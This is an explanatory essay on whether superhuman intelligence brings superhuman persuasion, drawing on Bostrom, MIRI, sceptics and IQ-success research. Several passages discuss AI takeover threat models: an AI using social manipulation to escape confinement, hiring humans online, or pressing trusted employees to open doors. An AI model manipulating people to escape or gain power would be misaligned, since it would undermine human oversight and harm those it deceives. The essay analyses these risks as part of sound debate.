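# Does persuasion scale with intelligence? Why brilliant people often change little, and what that implies for superhuman AI

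## What is the dispute about?

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, clearly better than the best human persuaders can. Some accounts of catastrophic AI risk assume that a system far more intelligent than people would have this ability more or less automatically. It could then persuade people to release it or work for it, even if its developers had confined it to a computer. Sceptics reply that the cleverest humans rarely hold much power and often lose arguments, so it is not obvious why a cleverer machine would do better.

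### The claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the assumption a well-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book describes a superintelligence as exceeding human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*). One chapter lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, they are intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own mind), strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and social manipulation. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants.

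Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He does not assume that an AI would gain every skill at once. It might start out socially clumsy but strong at AI research, and then use that research to build itself social skills.

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Bostrom treats great persuasive skill as something a superintelligence might have or acquire, whereas Altman expects it to come before superintelligence. A person could therefore believe that intelligence and persuasion have little to do with each other and still think Altman was right,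 because two loosely related abilities can arrive in either order.

### The argument against it

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Among humans, measured intelligence (a person's score on cognitive tests) goes only weakly with influence.
2. Among humans, measured intelligence also goes only weakly with persuasive skill.
3. The same pattern continues above the human range.
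4. So a superintelligence need not be a super-persuader.

The conclusion is only that a superintelligence need not be a super-persuader. Some superintelligence could still be one, perhaps because its developers trained it to be. This conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 supports a related conclusion, that a superintelligence need not be powerful. The everyday version of the argument (clever people don't run the world) states only premise 1, so it leaves out persuasion.

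Researchers can check the first two premises against data about people, but premise 3 is an extrapolation to a range no human has ever been in. As the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in a review of the book, Bostrom's side also extrapolates when it assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

### Three links, not one

Between a clever mind and a changed world lie three separate links.

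The link from **intelligence to persuasive skill** concerns how much a persuader can influence a given audience when they have the chance to address it. A brilliant mathematician who bores every listener has little of this skill.

The link from **persuasive skill to influence** involves other people. Influence is the effect a person or system has on what others do, and it depends on reach, trust and position as well as skill. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, treats persuasion as narrower than influence, because influence also includes things like coercion and exploitation. A tax inspector, for example, has influence even over people the inspector could not persuade. Within persuasion, the survey does not insist on a sharp line between honest argument and manipulation, and someone who presents only the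 convenient facts is doing some of both.

The link from **influence to lasting change** can fail even when persuasion succeeds. A campaigner may win a vote that the next government reverses, or excite a crowd that loses interest by the following month.

An argument about one link does not settle the others. Figures on the intelligence of presidents combine the first two links, so they cannot show whether a clever candidate failed to persuade or never got a hearing. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions on a questionnaire bears on skill alone. Altman's more recent worry is almost entirely about the second link. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it, including the model. That scenario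 requires enormous reach but no remarkable eloquence. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that people are "pretty hard to persuade", a point about audiences that would hold however clever the speaker was.

Persuasion is also only one way to change the world, and only one of Bostrom's six superpowers. Even if the sceptics are entirely right about persuasion, an AI might still achieve its goals by hacking, inventing things or making money.

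### Measuring intelligence

The argument relies on intelligence test scores. Intelligence here means the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many subjects. This is close to a definition that 52 researchers signed in 1994, which Gottfredson (1997) reprinted in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, that definition has since won widespread though not unanimous agreement among experts. It covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, but doesn't mention charm, trust or the handling of other people.

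People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. It does not matter much which tests they use to measure it. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two different sets of varied tests rank people in much the same order.

An IQ score expresses that kind of ranking as a number. Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to assess children with learning problems. Early IQs were quotients, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead compare people with others. Test-makers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread around the average, at 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two SDs above average, and Gottfredson puts about 3% of Americans above that score.

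Because IQ is a ranking, it has no true zero, and a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. The problem is worse for machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that would fit any machine. It rejects IQ-style scoring because a score always describes performance relative to some group, while machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. An AI with "an IQ of 1,000" would be 60 SDs above the human average, and there is no group of people against which to calibrate that score.

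A correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, which found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. If the relationship is a straight line, pupils one standard deviation above average in intelligence typically get grades about half a standard deviation above average, though individual pupils vary widely. The square of 0.54 is about 0.29, so differences in intelligence statistically account for roughly 29% of the variation in grades. When sceptics say that intelligence is "only weakly" related to influence or persuasive skill, they mean a correlation well below the one for grades.

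A correlation also depends on which people the researchers study. German schools sort most pupils by achievement after the fourth year, and within each type of school the correlation between intelligence and grades is lower because the pupils differ less from one another. This effect, called range restriction, can also lower correlations in studies of only professors or only presidents.

### How to win by definition

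The question disappears if intelligence is defined as success. Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Looser versions are common. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, podcast host Patel (2026) describes offering one in conversation and being told that, in that case, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point and added that, by that definition, the most intelligent person who ever lived was Stalin.

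Defining intelligence as the ability to get what one wants creates a more serious problem than an absurd ranking. Persuading people is one of the main ways of getting what one wants, so a more intelligent system would by definition be a better persuader wherever persuasion helps, and no experiment could show otherwise. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument would fail for the same reason, whatever the evidence about politicians. Legg and Hutter noted a similar problem with animals, remarking that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

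The Stalin example is a stronger objection to the loose definition than to the careful one. Legg and Hutter ask for success across a *wide range* of environments, and Stalin's record comes from one, at the head of a ruling party with a secret police. Nobody knows how he would have done in an unrelated field such as chemistry. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggests a further refinement: dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. That lowers Stalin's score again, since he had the resources of a whole state. Both refinements make the ranking more sensible, but neither solves the problem with the question about persuasion, because skill at moving people still counts towards the intelligence score that is supposed to predict it.

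Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also describes an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, and lists "social skills" by name alongside scientific creativity and wisdom. A machine that met this description would be socially gifted by definition. The remaining dispute is whether a machine that becomes superb at science, mathematics and programming would also become superb at persuasion in the process, or could easily make itself so.

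Sceptics can also cheat, by defining intelligence too narrowly. Patel mentions the option of reducing it to manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, which would make a weak link to persuasion unsurprising. But working out what another person believes and fears is also reasoning, and a fair definition has to include it.

### Three forms of superintelligence

"More intelligent" can mean several things, and the human evidence does not bear on them equally. Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading-group summaries, describes:

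- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is especially good at jobs that split into parts.
- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, rather as humans do things that other animals cannot.

On Bostrom's view any of these could eventually produce the others, so the distinction matters most early on.

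IQ comparisons are mostly evidence about the quality of intelligence, since they compare single human minds running at roughly the same speed. A faster persuader would have much more time to plan each reply, but the listener would still read and think at a human pace. The number of persuaders may matter more. The task of persuading a million people separately can be divided almost perfectly, and a digital system can copy itself, so every listener could have their own persuader. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it, but people could talk to AI copies in real time. Even if each copy were no more persuasive than a decent salesperson, together they could have more influence than any single salesperson ever had.

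### Four tiers of persuasive ability

"Superhuman" needs a scale as well. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, proposes four admittedly crude tiers:

| Tier | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Median person | An ordinary human |
| Median professional | A typical professional at their own task, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating |
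| Peak human | The best in each setting, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton talking politics in person |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than those peaks in several important respects |

Linch's best guess is that, as of September 2026, AI is between the first two tiers, despite stronger results in experiments. Linch uses "persuasion" very broadly here, to include capturing attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies or religions.

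The names in the third row show how hard it is to separate skill from influence. Kissinger negotiated on behalf of the United States, and some of his apparent persuasiveness surely came from having the country behind him. An AI with the same skill but without his office would not get the same results.

The top tier of Linch's scale is also far below Bostrom's threshold. A system that negotiated better than Kissinger and talked better than Clinton would count as superhuman for Linch. To have Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, it would have to outdo all the advertisers, political parties, churches and governments on Earth combined.

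## Why do sceptics doubt that intelligence gives power over people?

The sceptics give quite different reasons, and several of them hardly mention persuasion. Some think a cleverer mind would gain little persuasive skill. Others expect that even a very eloquent AI would lack the authority to get much done, or that its long-range plans would fail.

### Does more intelligence always bring more power?

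Davis (2014) raises the most general objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replies that a much larger increase, over the evolution of animal brains before humans, had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to stand to people roughly as people stand to mice. Davis suggests that the better comparison may be an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant doesn't rule mice despite its vastly bigger brain.

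This argument challenges the whole chain from intelligence to a changed world, but concludes only that power need not keep pace with intelligence. Davis doesn't claim that an AI would be bad with people. But he says a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would put everyone off. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) accepts that an AI could learn to understand human morality, but adds that it could do so without becoming moral, much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. If so, an AI could meet Davis's condition and still be dangerous.

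MIRI's main complaint is that Davis makes Bostrom's claims stronger than they are. It argues that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage. It also considers the elephant a poor guide, because the improvements engineers might make to a machine have little in common with the differences between mammal brains. Speed is the clearest example. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if its users are willing to wait. MIRI replies that saving time is the worry, and calculates that a mind working a million times faster than a human's could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour.

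The argument from speed works well for mathematics but less well for persuasion, where the listener still thinks at a human pace. If a listener takes ten seconds to reply, a mind a million times faster than ours gets the equivalent of nearly four months to plan its next sentence. But nobody knows how much that planning would improve the sentence, and the machine must still wait for the reply to find out whether it worked. MIRI concedes a similar limit in physics, where progress might depend on first building a massive particle accelerator.

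### Cats, dogs and toys

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used two examples about pets to argue against superhuman persuasion in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can work out ways to persuade this one, but if it doesn't want to go in, his far greater intelligence doesn't help. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair. He replies that an AI would also start out without a usable body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

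In the other story, the cat belongs to Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly. Einstein can grab the cat, but that takes muscle rather than intellect, and the cat may still resist successfully. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to make people do what it wants.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use the same kind of example in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) when they discuss Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, has seen the diminishing returns to an intelligence advantage. They say almost nothing else about persuasion in the long essay, which is mostly about planning.

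These examples challenge the idea that intelligence makes someone persuasive. Hawking can't say anything that interests the cat. A sceptic can argue that persuading people has a similar limit, because a persuader needs to offer or threaten something the listener cares about, and beyond some point extra intelligence doesn't supply more of it.

Yet people do get cats into carriers, for example by leaving the carrier open in the living room for a week with a blanket and some food inside. They get bones from dogs by throwing a ball or offering a piece of chicken, and toys from toddlers by offering a better toy. If nothing else works, they pick the animal up. A person is much better at this than another dog would be, and much of the advantage comes from intelligence, since these methods take foresight and some knowledge of what the other party likes. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*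 (2017) remarks that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time for operant conditioning, or training the cat with rewards or punishments.

Argument fails with the cat because cats don't follow arguments. People routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so, as MIRI points out, they are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through speech or text alone.

Sceptics can fairly object that all the methods that work on animals require something besides intelligence, such as a hand to hold the chicken, someone in the room to throw the ball, or arms strong enough to lift a struggling cat. Hawking could know everything about conditioning and still be unable to open the tin of food. MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy. Hawking could have asked an assistant to deal with the cat, and an AI could hire someone to do it through the odd-job service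 TaskRabbit. It could also trade shares, rent computing power, and telephone people.

But hiring takes money and an account, and people answered Hawking's requests partly because he was Stephen Hawking. An AI that its developers have properly confined has only what they let it have. The rejoinder therefore holds, but it is now about influence rather than skill, because what the AI lacks is resources and standing. Even so, a persuader without a body can offer people things that a cat has no use for, such as a medical diagnosis or a working computer program. An AI can deliver either as text, and many people would do quite a lot to get one.

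Cegłowski also argues that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, there is no guarantee that an AI could "think like a human" any more than people can think like cats. If he is right, persuasive skill could fall as intelligence rose far beyond ours. But the comparison is flawed, because people have no written record of how cats think, whereas language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, including a great deal of arguing, flattering and selling.

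Sceptics also cite the Australian army's attempt to kill emus with machine guns in the 1930s, which failed as the birds scattered. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. That seems right about pest control, and it may carry over to persuasion, since a persuader who can try repeatedly can learn from its failures. But people, unlike emus, can warn each other about a trick in writing, and the trick then works less well.

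Cegłowski's best point about persuasion is that it can be sensible to reject an argument that seems airtight because of who is making it. If people in funny robes come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years, their case may seem airtight after an hour, but a sensible listener may still send them away because everything about them looks like a cult. Cegłowski learned to be wary in Vermont, where he used to drive home at night listening to conspiracy theorists on the radio and arrive terrified. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". Once listeners like him stop treating a brilliant argument as proof, a more brilliant one is little more likely to persuade them. However, this defence depends on noticing that something is off, which is harder when the argument comes from an AI that has spent two years helping the listener with their tax returns.

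### Persuading people against their own interests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think there is little room to improve on the best human persuaders. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that machines beat people easily at chess because chess rewards speed, and that most real work doesn't need such speed. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning unavoidable error because the outcome is partly random, and they think people are already near that limit.

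Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction applies particularly to humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The condition about self-interest is important. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experiments on AI persuasion usually ask too little of participants. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an earlier study of language models' abilities. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. In others they could lose a little, for instance by giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Success at either task is weak evidence that an AI could talk somebody into something dangerous.

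How bold the prediction is depends on what counts as acting against one's interest. If it includes a pensioner wiring her savings to a fraudster because she thinks she is protecting them, then human con artists already get people to act against their interest regularly, and there is no obvious reason to think they have reached the limit of what is possible. If only knowing self-harm counts, the prediction is much safer but matters less. The fraudster did not need the pensioner to know she was harming herself, and an AI with bad intentions would seldom need its victims to know either.

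*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the objection further. It argues that people have good reason to believe an AI that is usually right, and that the danger is that they may not notice or look into the part that is wrong. It therefore rejects the picture of the persuader as a salesman pushing against resistance. This is also a forecast, and nobody has shown that it would happen, but it describes a route to persuasion that a test of open self-sacrifice would miss.

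Narayanan and Kapoor also give too little support for the idea that persuasion has a limit. An election forecaster faces some uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove. It is less clear what the equivalent limit would be for a salesperson, or how anyone would know that the best ones were close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs care about minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion. If an AI succeeded on its four-hundredth message, after any human would have given up, someone could attribute that to stamina and say the prediction still stands, but the person would still have given in.

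### Circumstances, authority and trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They attribute human power to technology, since modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. For the same reason, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. A fair test of an AI persuader would therefore let the listener ask another AI for a second opinion, though it is unclear whether listeners would actually ask.

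François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, made a related argument about individuals in a 2017 essay. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes him as saying that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and never seen a written word. Chollet thinks an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would likewise probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings, and they don't.

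Chollet's evidence is about IQ. According to Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he grants that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than a person with an IQ of 70. But he sees no evidence that someone at 170 is likely to have more impact in their field than someone at 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, reported 124, scores that many mediocre scientists share.

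The famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 650,000 reaches 170, while roughly one in eleven falls between 120 and 140. Even if a person at 170 were a thousand times more likely to make a great discovery, nearly all great discoveries would still come from the larger group. Only studies of many people can show whether the benefits of intelligence level off. MIRI also objects that differences among humans are too small to set a limit for machines.

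Chollet's point about circumstances holds without the IQ figures, and it applies fairly well to the link between persuasive skill and influence. A brilliant orator in a village of 200 people can sway at most 200 people. The point is less reassuring about AI, because a popular chatbot starts with an audience that no orator has ever had.

Patel argues that power in real life comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because he is the best problem-solver on Earth. As Patel puts it, "the physicists are not running the world". Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, even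 though having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

Patel claims that training AI systems to be very good at valuable tasks such as coding is not strongly tied to power. He doesn't conclude that AI will be harmless or politically inept, and he says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He expects automated firms to beat their rivals in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

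This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever machine could gain power through talk alone, but a weaker objection to the idea that persuasion matters at all, because somebody has to acquire the authority in the first place. Trump won elections by getting tens of millions of people to vote for him. An AI might need less eloquence, since people can give a system authority merely because it does useful work. One reader of Patel's essay also objected that a human leader has to win the cooperation of people who have rivalries with each other, while thousands of nearly identical AI copies might cooperate without a leader they trusted. The copies would still need human trust for anything that only humans could do or permit.

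Leaders who already have authority can also fail to get people to cooperate. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way the world resists plans, and other people are its greatest source. Vladimir Putin had dictatorial power, but he planned the invasion of Ukraine largely in secret and depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that had to act through people would also depend on what they told it. Some of them would try to cheat it, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they banded together to manipulate the software that managed them and raise fares.

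Elkus's other large example is the failure of American public health authorities, despite their expertise, to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He concedes that none of this decisively refutes the catastrophic scenarios. The mask campaign needed most of the population to comply, whereas the AI in the scenario Elkus mocks approaches many people in positions of trust and needs only enough of them to give in. A fraudster can make a good living even if 999 out of 1,000 people turn him down. Friction is therefore a much better reason to doubt that an AI could govern a country smoothly than to doubt that it could get an employee to open a door.

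### Plans that outrun prediction

In their main argument, Barak and Edelman expect superior information processing to bring diminishing returns over long horizons and among large numbers of people who are hard to predict. It helps a great deal in engineering, where others can judge a design on its merits. Heads of companies and countries, however, follow strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until the results are known. Barak and Edelman find some support in Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives and politicians rank below doctors.

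Weather forecasting is their model. Sophisticated methods beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until nobody does better than a rule of thumb. The mathematics of chaos, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow quickly, explains why extra ability buys so little. If a forecaster's initial error is *e*, and errors double in every period of length *d*, then after a time *t* the error is about *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens at

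*t* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every week and the initial error is a hundredth of the size that ruins the forecast. The forecast then lasts between six and seven weeks. A rival who starts with an error a thousand times smaller gets only ten more weeks. Barak and Edelman don't claim that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system, so applying the formula to politics is an analogy. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* draws the general lesson that some tasks leave little room above human performance because they are too hard for any intelligence to do well, rather than because they are easy, like noughts and crosses.

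Long plans also require trust. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation, just as the only explanation for a chess engine's queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of possible moves. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so. They think the board would do better to keep a human in charge, with AI engineers and advisers. A scheming AI would therefore have to compete with people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

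Their last reason is that AI systems are hard to train on long tasks. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, about 36% of attempts get through 20 steps and 0.6% get through 100. Developers have since trained AI systems on much longer tasks than 2022 systems could manage, so this was less of a barrier than it looked. But many of those tasks, such as writing software, give results that a computer can check quickly, whereas nobody can rerun a ten-year political movement many times to see what works.

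Most of this concerns the link between influence and lasting change. We can learn very little from it about persuasive skill, because a single act of persuasion is usually short. A sales call ends within the hour, and the seller knows at once whether it worked. By Barak and Edelman's own standard, AI should excel at this sort of task, and they list marketing among the fields where they expect it to surpass current human performance. That expectation fits poorly with the example of the dog and the bone.

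Readers raised other objections to the sceptics' arguments. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay noted that scientists pursue distant goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Another commenter wrote that the sceptics have to rule out every long-range scheme, because an AI would need only one that worked. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that a machine could do much better than people while still being far from all-knowing.

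*You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how chaos limits planning, since no pinball player can foresee where the ball will go after many bounces. The most useful reply came from a reader, who said that clever agents avoid situations where they would need such foresight. Political campaigners do something similar when they poll, change the message and poll again. A persuader who stays in touch with an audience can correct mistakes as they appear, and so needs much less foresight than one who can't adjust a plan after starting it.

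## How well does measured intelligence predict success and high office?

Measured intelligence predicts educational attainment fairly well, occupation less well, and income only weakly. Politicians and chief executives score above average, though usually below doctors. These findings come from studies of thousands of people, and in one case more than a million, so they are much better evidence about the sceptics' first premise than Feynman's IQ or Stalin's career.

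### Education, jobs and income

The sociologist Tarmo Strenze published the standard meta-analysis in 2007 and reprinted it in a doctoral thesis, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015). The meta-analysis covers only longitudinal studies, which test people's intelligence first and record their socioeconomic success years later. Forty-nine data sets had the necessary information, 36 of them American. Strenze left out samples of university students or of a single company's staff to avoid range restriction.

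| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with parents' social and economic status | How often the higher scorer comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 0.38 | 64% |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.18 | 56% |

The last column gives the probability that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score also has more education, a more prestigious job or a higher income. This probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the outcome's correlation with intelligence. The formula assumes that both quantities follow bell curves, which is only roughly true of income. A correlation of zero gives 50%, and the figure for income is only a little higher. Intelligence statistically accounts for about 31% of the variation in education but only 4% of the variation in income.

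The correlation between intelligence and income depends a lot on age. It is almost zero among people in their early twenties, presumably because many high scorers are still studying, but reaches 0.27 in the early thirties and 0.31 in the late thirties. When Strenze kept only the samples that took the test before age 19 and reported their income after age 29, the overall correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.23.

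That is still low, but nothing else predicts income much better. In another meta-analysis that Strenze cites, the best predictor was level of education, with a correlation of 0.29. Personality traits such as extroversion and conscientiousness had correlations of 0.10 or less.

The thesis also collects meta-analyses of narrower kinds of success. Intelligence correlates at 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, at 0.28 with promotions, and at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group. Becoming a leader is the closest of these to influence, and its correlation with intelligence is less than half the 0.54 for school grades. So if "weakly" allows for some correlation, the sceptics' first premise looks about right for ordinary groups of people.

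These correlations don't prove that intelligence causes success. Strenze describes three possible explanations. Clever people may do better because they are better at solving problems. Well-off parents may raise children who do well both on tests and in life. Or schools and employers may select people by their test scores, so that high scorers get ahead whatever the tests measure.

Family background can't fully explain why intelligence predicts success, because parents' status would then be the better predictor, and it isn't. Researchers who adjust for parents' education, occupation and income still find that intelligence predicts success, although family background also has its own effect. *More than general intelligence*, a study of abilities in different occupations, notes that research within families also suggests intelligence has a causal effect.

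It is harder to say how much of the correlation arises because colleges admit students by test score. When Strenze wrote, American colleges relied heavily on the SAT and ACT, entrance exams whose results correlate strongly with IQ, but hardly anyone had studied how much this selection contributes. If it contributes a lot, admissions policy produces part of the advantage, and an equally clever person who never sat the exam would miss that part.

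### Do the highest earners score highest?

A single correlation for a whole population can hide what happens at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) therefore examines how ability varies among the very successful, using Swedish register data on men who had taken the army's compulsory test. According to Big Think, the data covered 59,387 men tested in 1971–1977 or 1980–1999.

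Across the whole sample, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population average, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

Keuschnigg and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern for prestigious jobs. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability. In an announcement, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck probably plays a major role in top wages, along with the social environment a person is born into. It also notes that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

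A similar study in Finland found a different pattern among the highest earners. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared Finnish conscripts' scores on the army's cognitive test with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. For the bottom 90% of earners, the curve is almost the same as in Sweden. Average ability is flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then rises. But in Finland it keeps rising all the way to the top, and gets steeper. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average cognitive score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

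In the wage data, Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top 1% with a single typical figure. This hides differences among the best-paid and should make the curve flatter at the top. Terviö still found it rising, which makes the result more convincing.

Nobody knows why the two countries differ. Terviö suggests that their data may separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for rich people. Another possibility is that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the army test, which men there took before their service began, whereas Finland tested men who were already serving. Terviö finds neither explanation fully satisfying, so we shouldn't treat the Swedish plateau as a general law.

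Even if the plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra intelligence stops raising people's pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how clever people are at each level of pay, which doesn't directly show how much people earn at each level of ability. Suppose that pay is ability plus luck, and that luck is occasionally enormous. Each extra point of ability then adds the same amount to a person's expected pay, however clever they already are. But most of the highest earners will have had enormous luck, and their average ability may be unremarkable.

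Terviö also grouped men by test score and calculated each group's average later earnings. Earnings rose with scores across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top.

### Is there a threshold?

Chollet's claim that an IQ of 170 brings no more impact than an IQ of 130 is a version of the idea that extra intelligence stops helping above some threshold. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes a common version, in which the benefits for creativity and academic achievement level off at an IQ of around 120. If that version were true, about one person in eleven would already be intelligent enough to get the full benefit.

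The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University. In 1921 he began following about 1,500 gifted Californian children, most of whom had IQs above 135. Many did well in the professions, but none won a Nobel Prize. Terman's team had tested and turned away two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won the prize in physics.

The lack of Nobel laureates in Terman's group is weak evidence for a threshold, because a group that small would probably have none whether or not a threshold exists. Suppose that one child in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and that all the winners come from the 1% of children with the highest IQs. A child in that 1% would then have a one in 10,000 chance of winning. Among 1,500 such children we would expect 0.15 winners, so the chance of finding at least one would be about one in seven.

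The cases of Shockley and Alvarez show that a child can miss a high cut-off on one test and still become a great physicist. That could be because an IQ of 135 isn't necessary for great physics, or because the test underrated them. Their cases don't show whether a higher score would have improved a child's chances. Strenze excluded Terman's group from the meta-analysis because its members' scores covered a restricted range.

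The psychologist Julian Stanley devised a better approach in 1971, when he founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish very able children from one another, because these children all get nearly every question right. Stanley instead gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for students about to finish high school. Their scores varied widely, even among children in the top 1% for their age.

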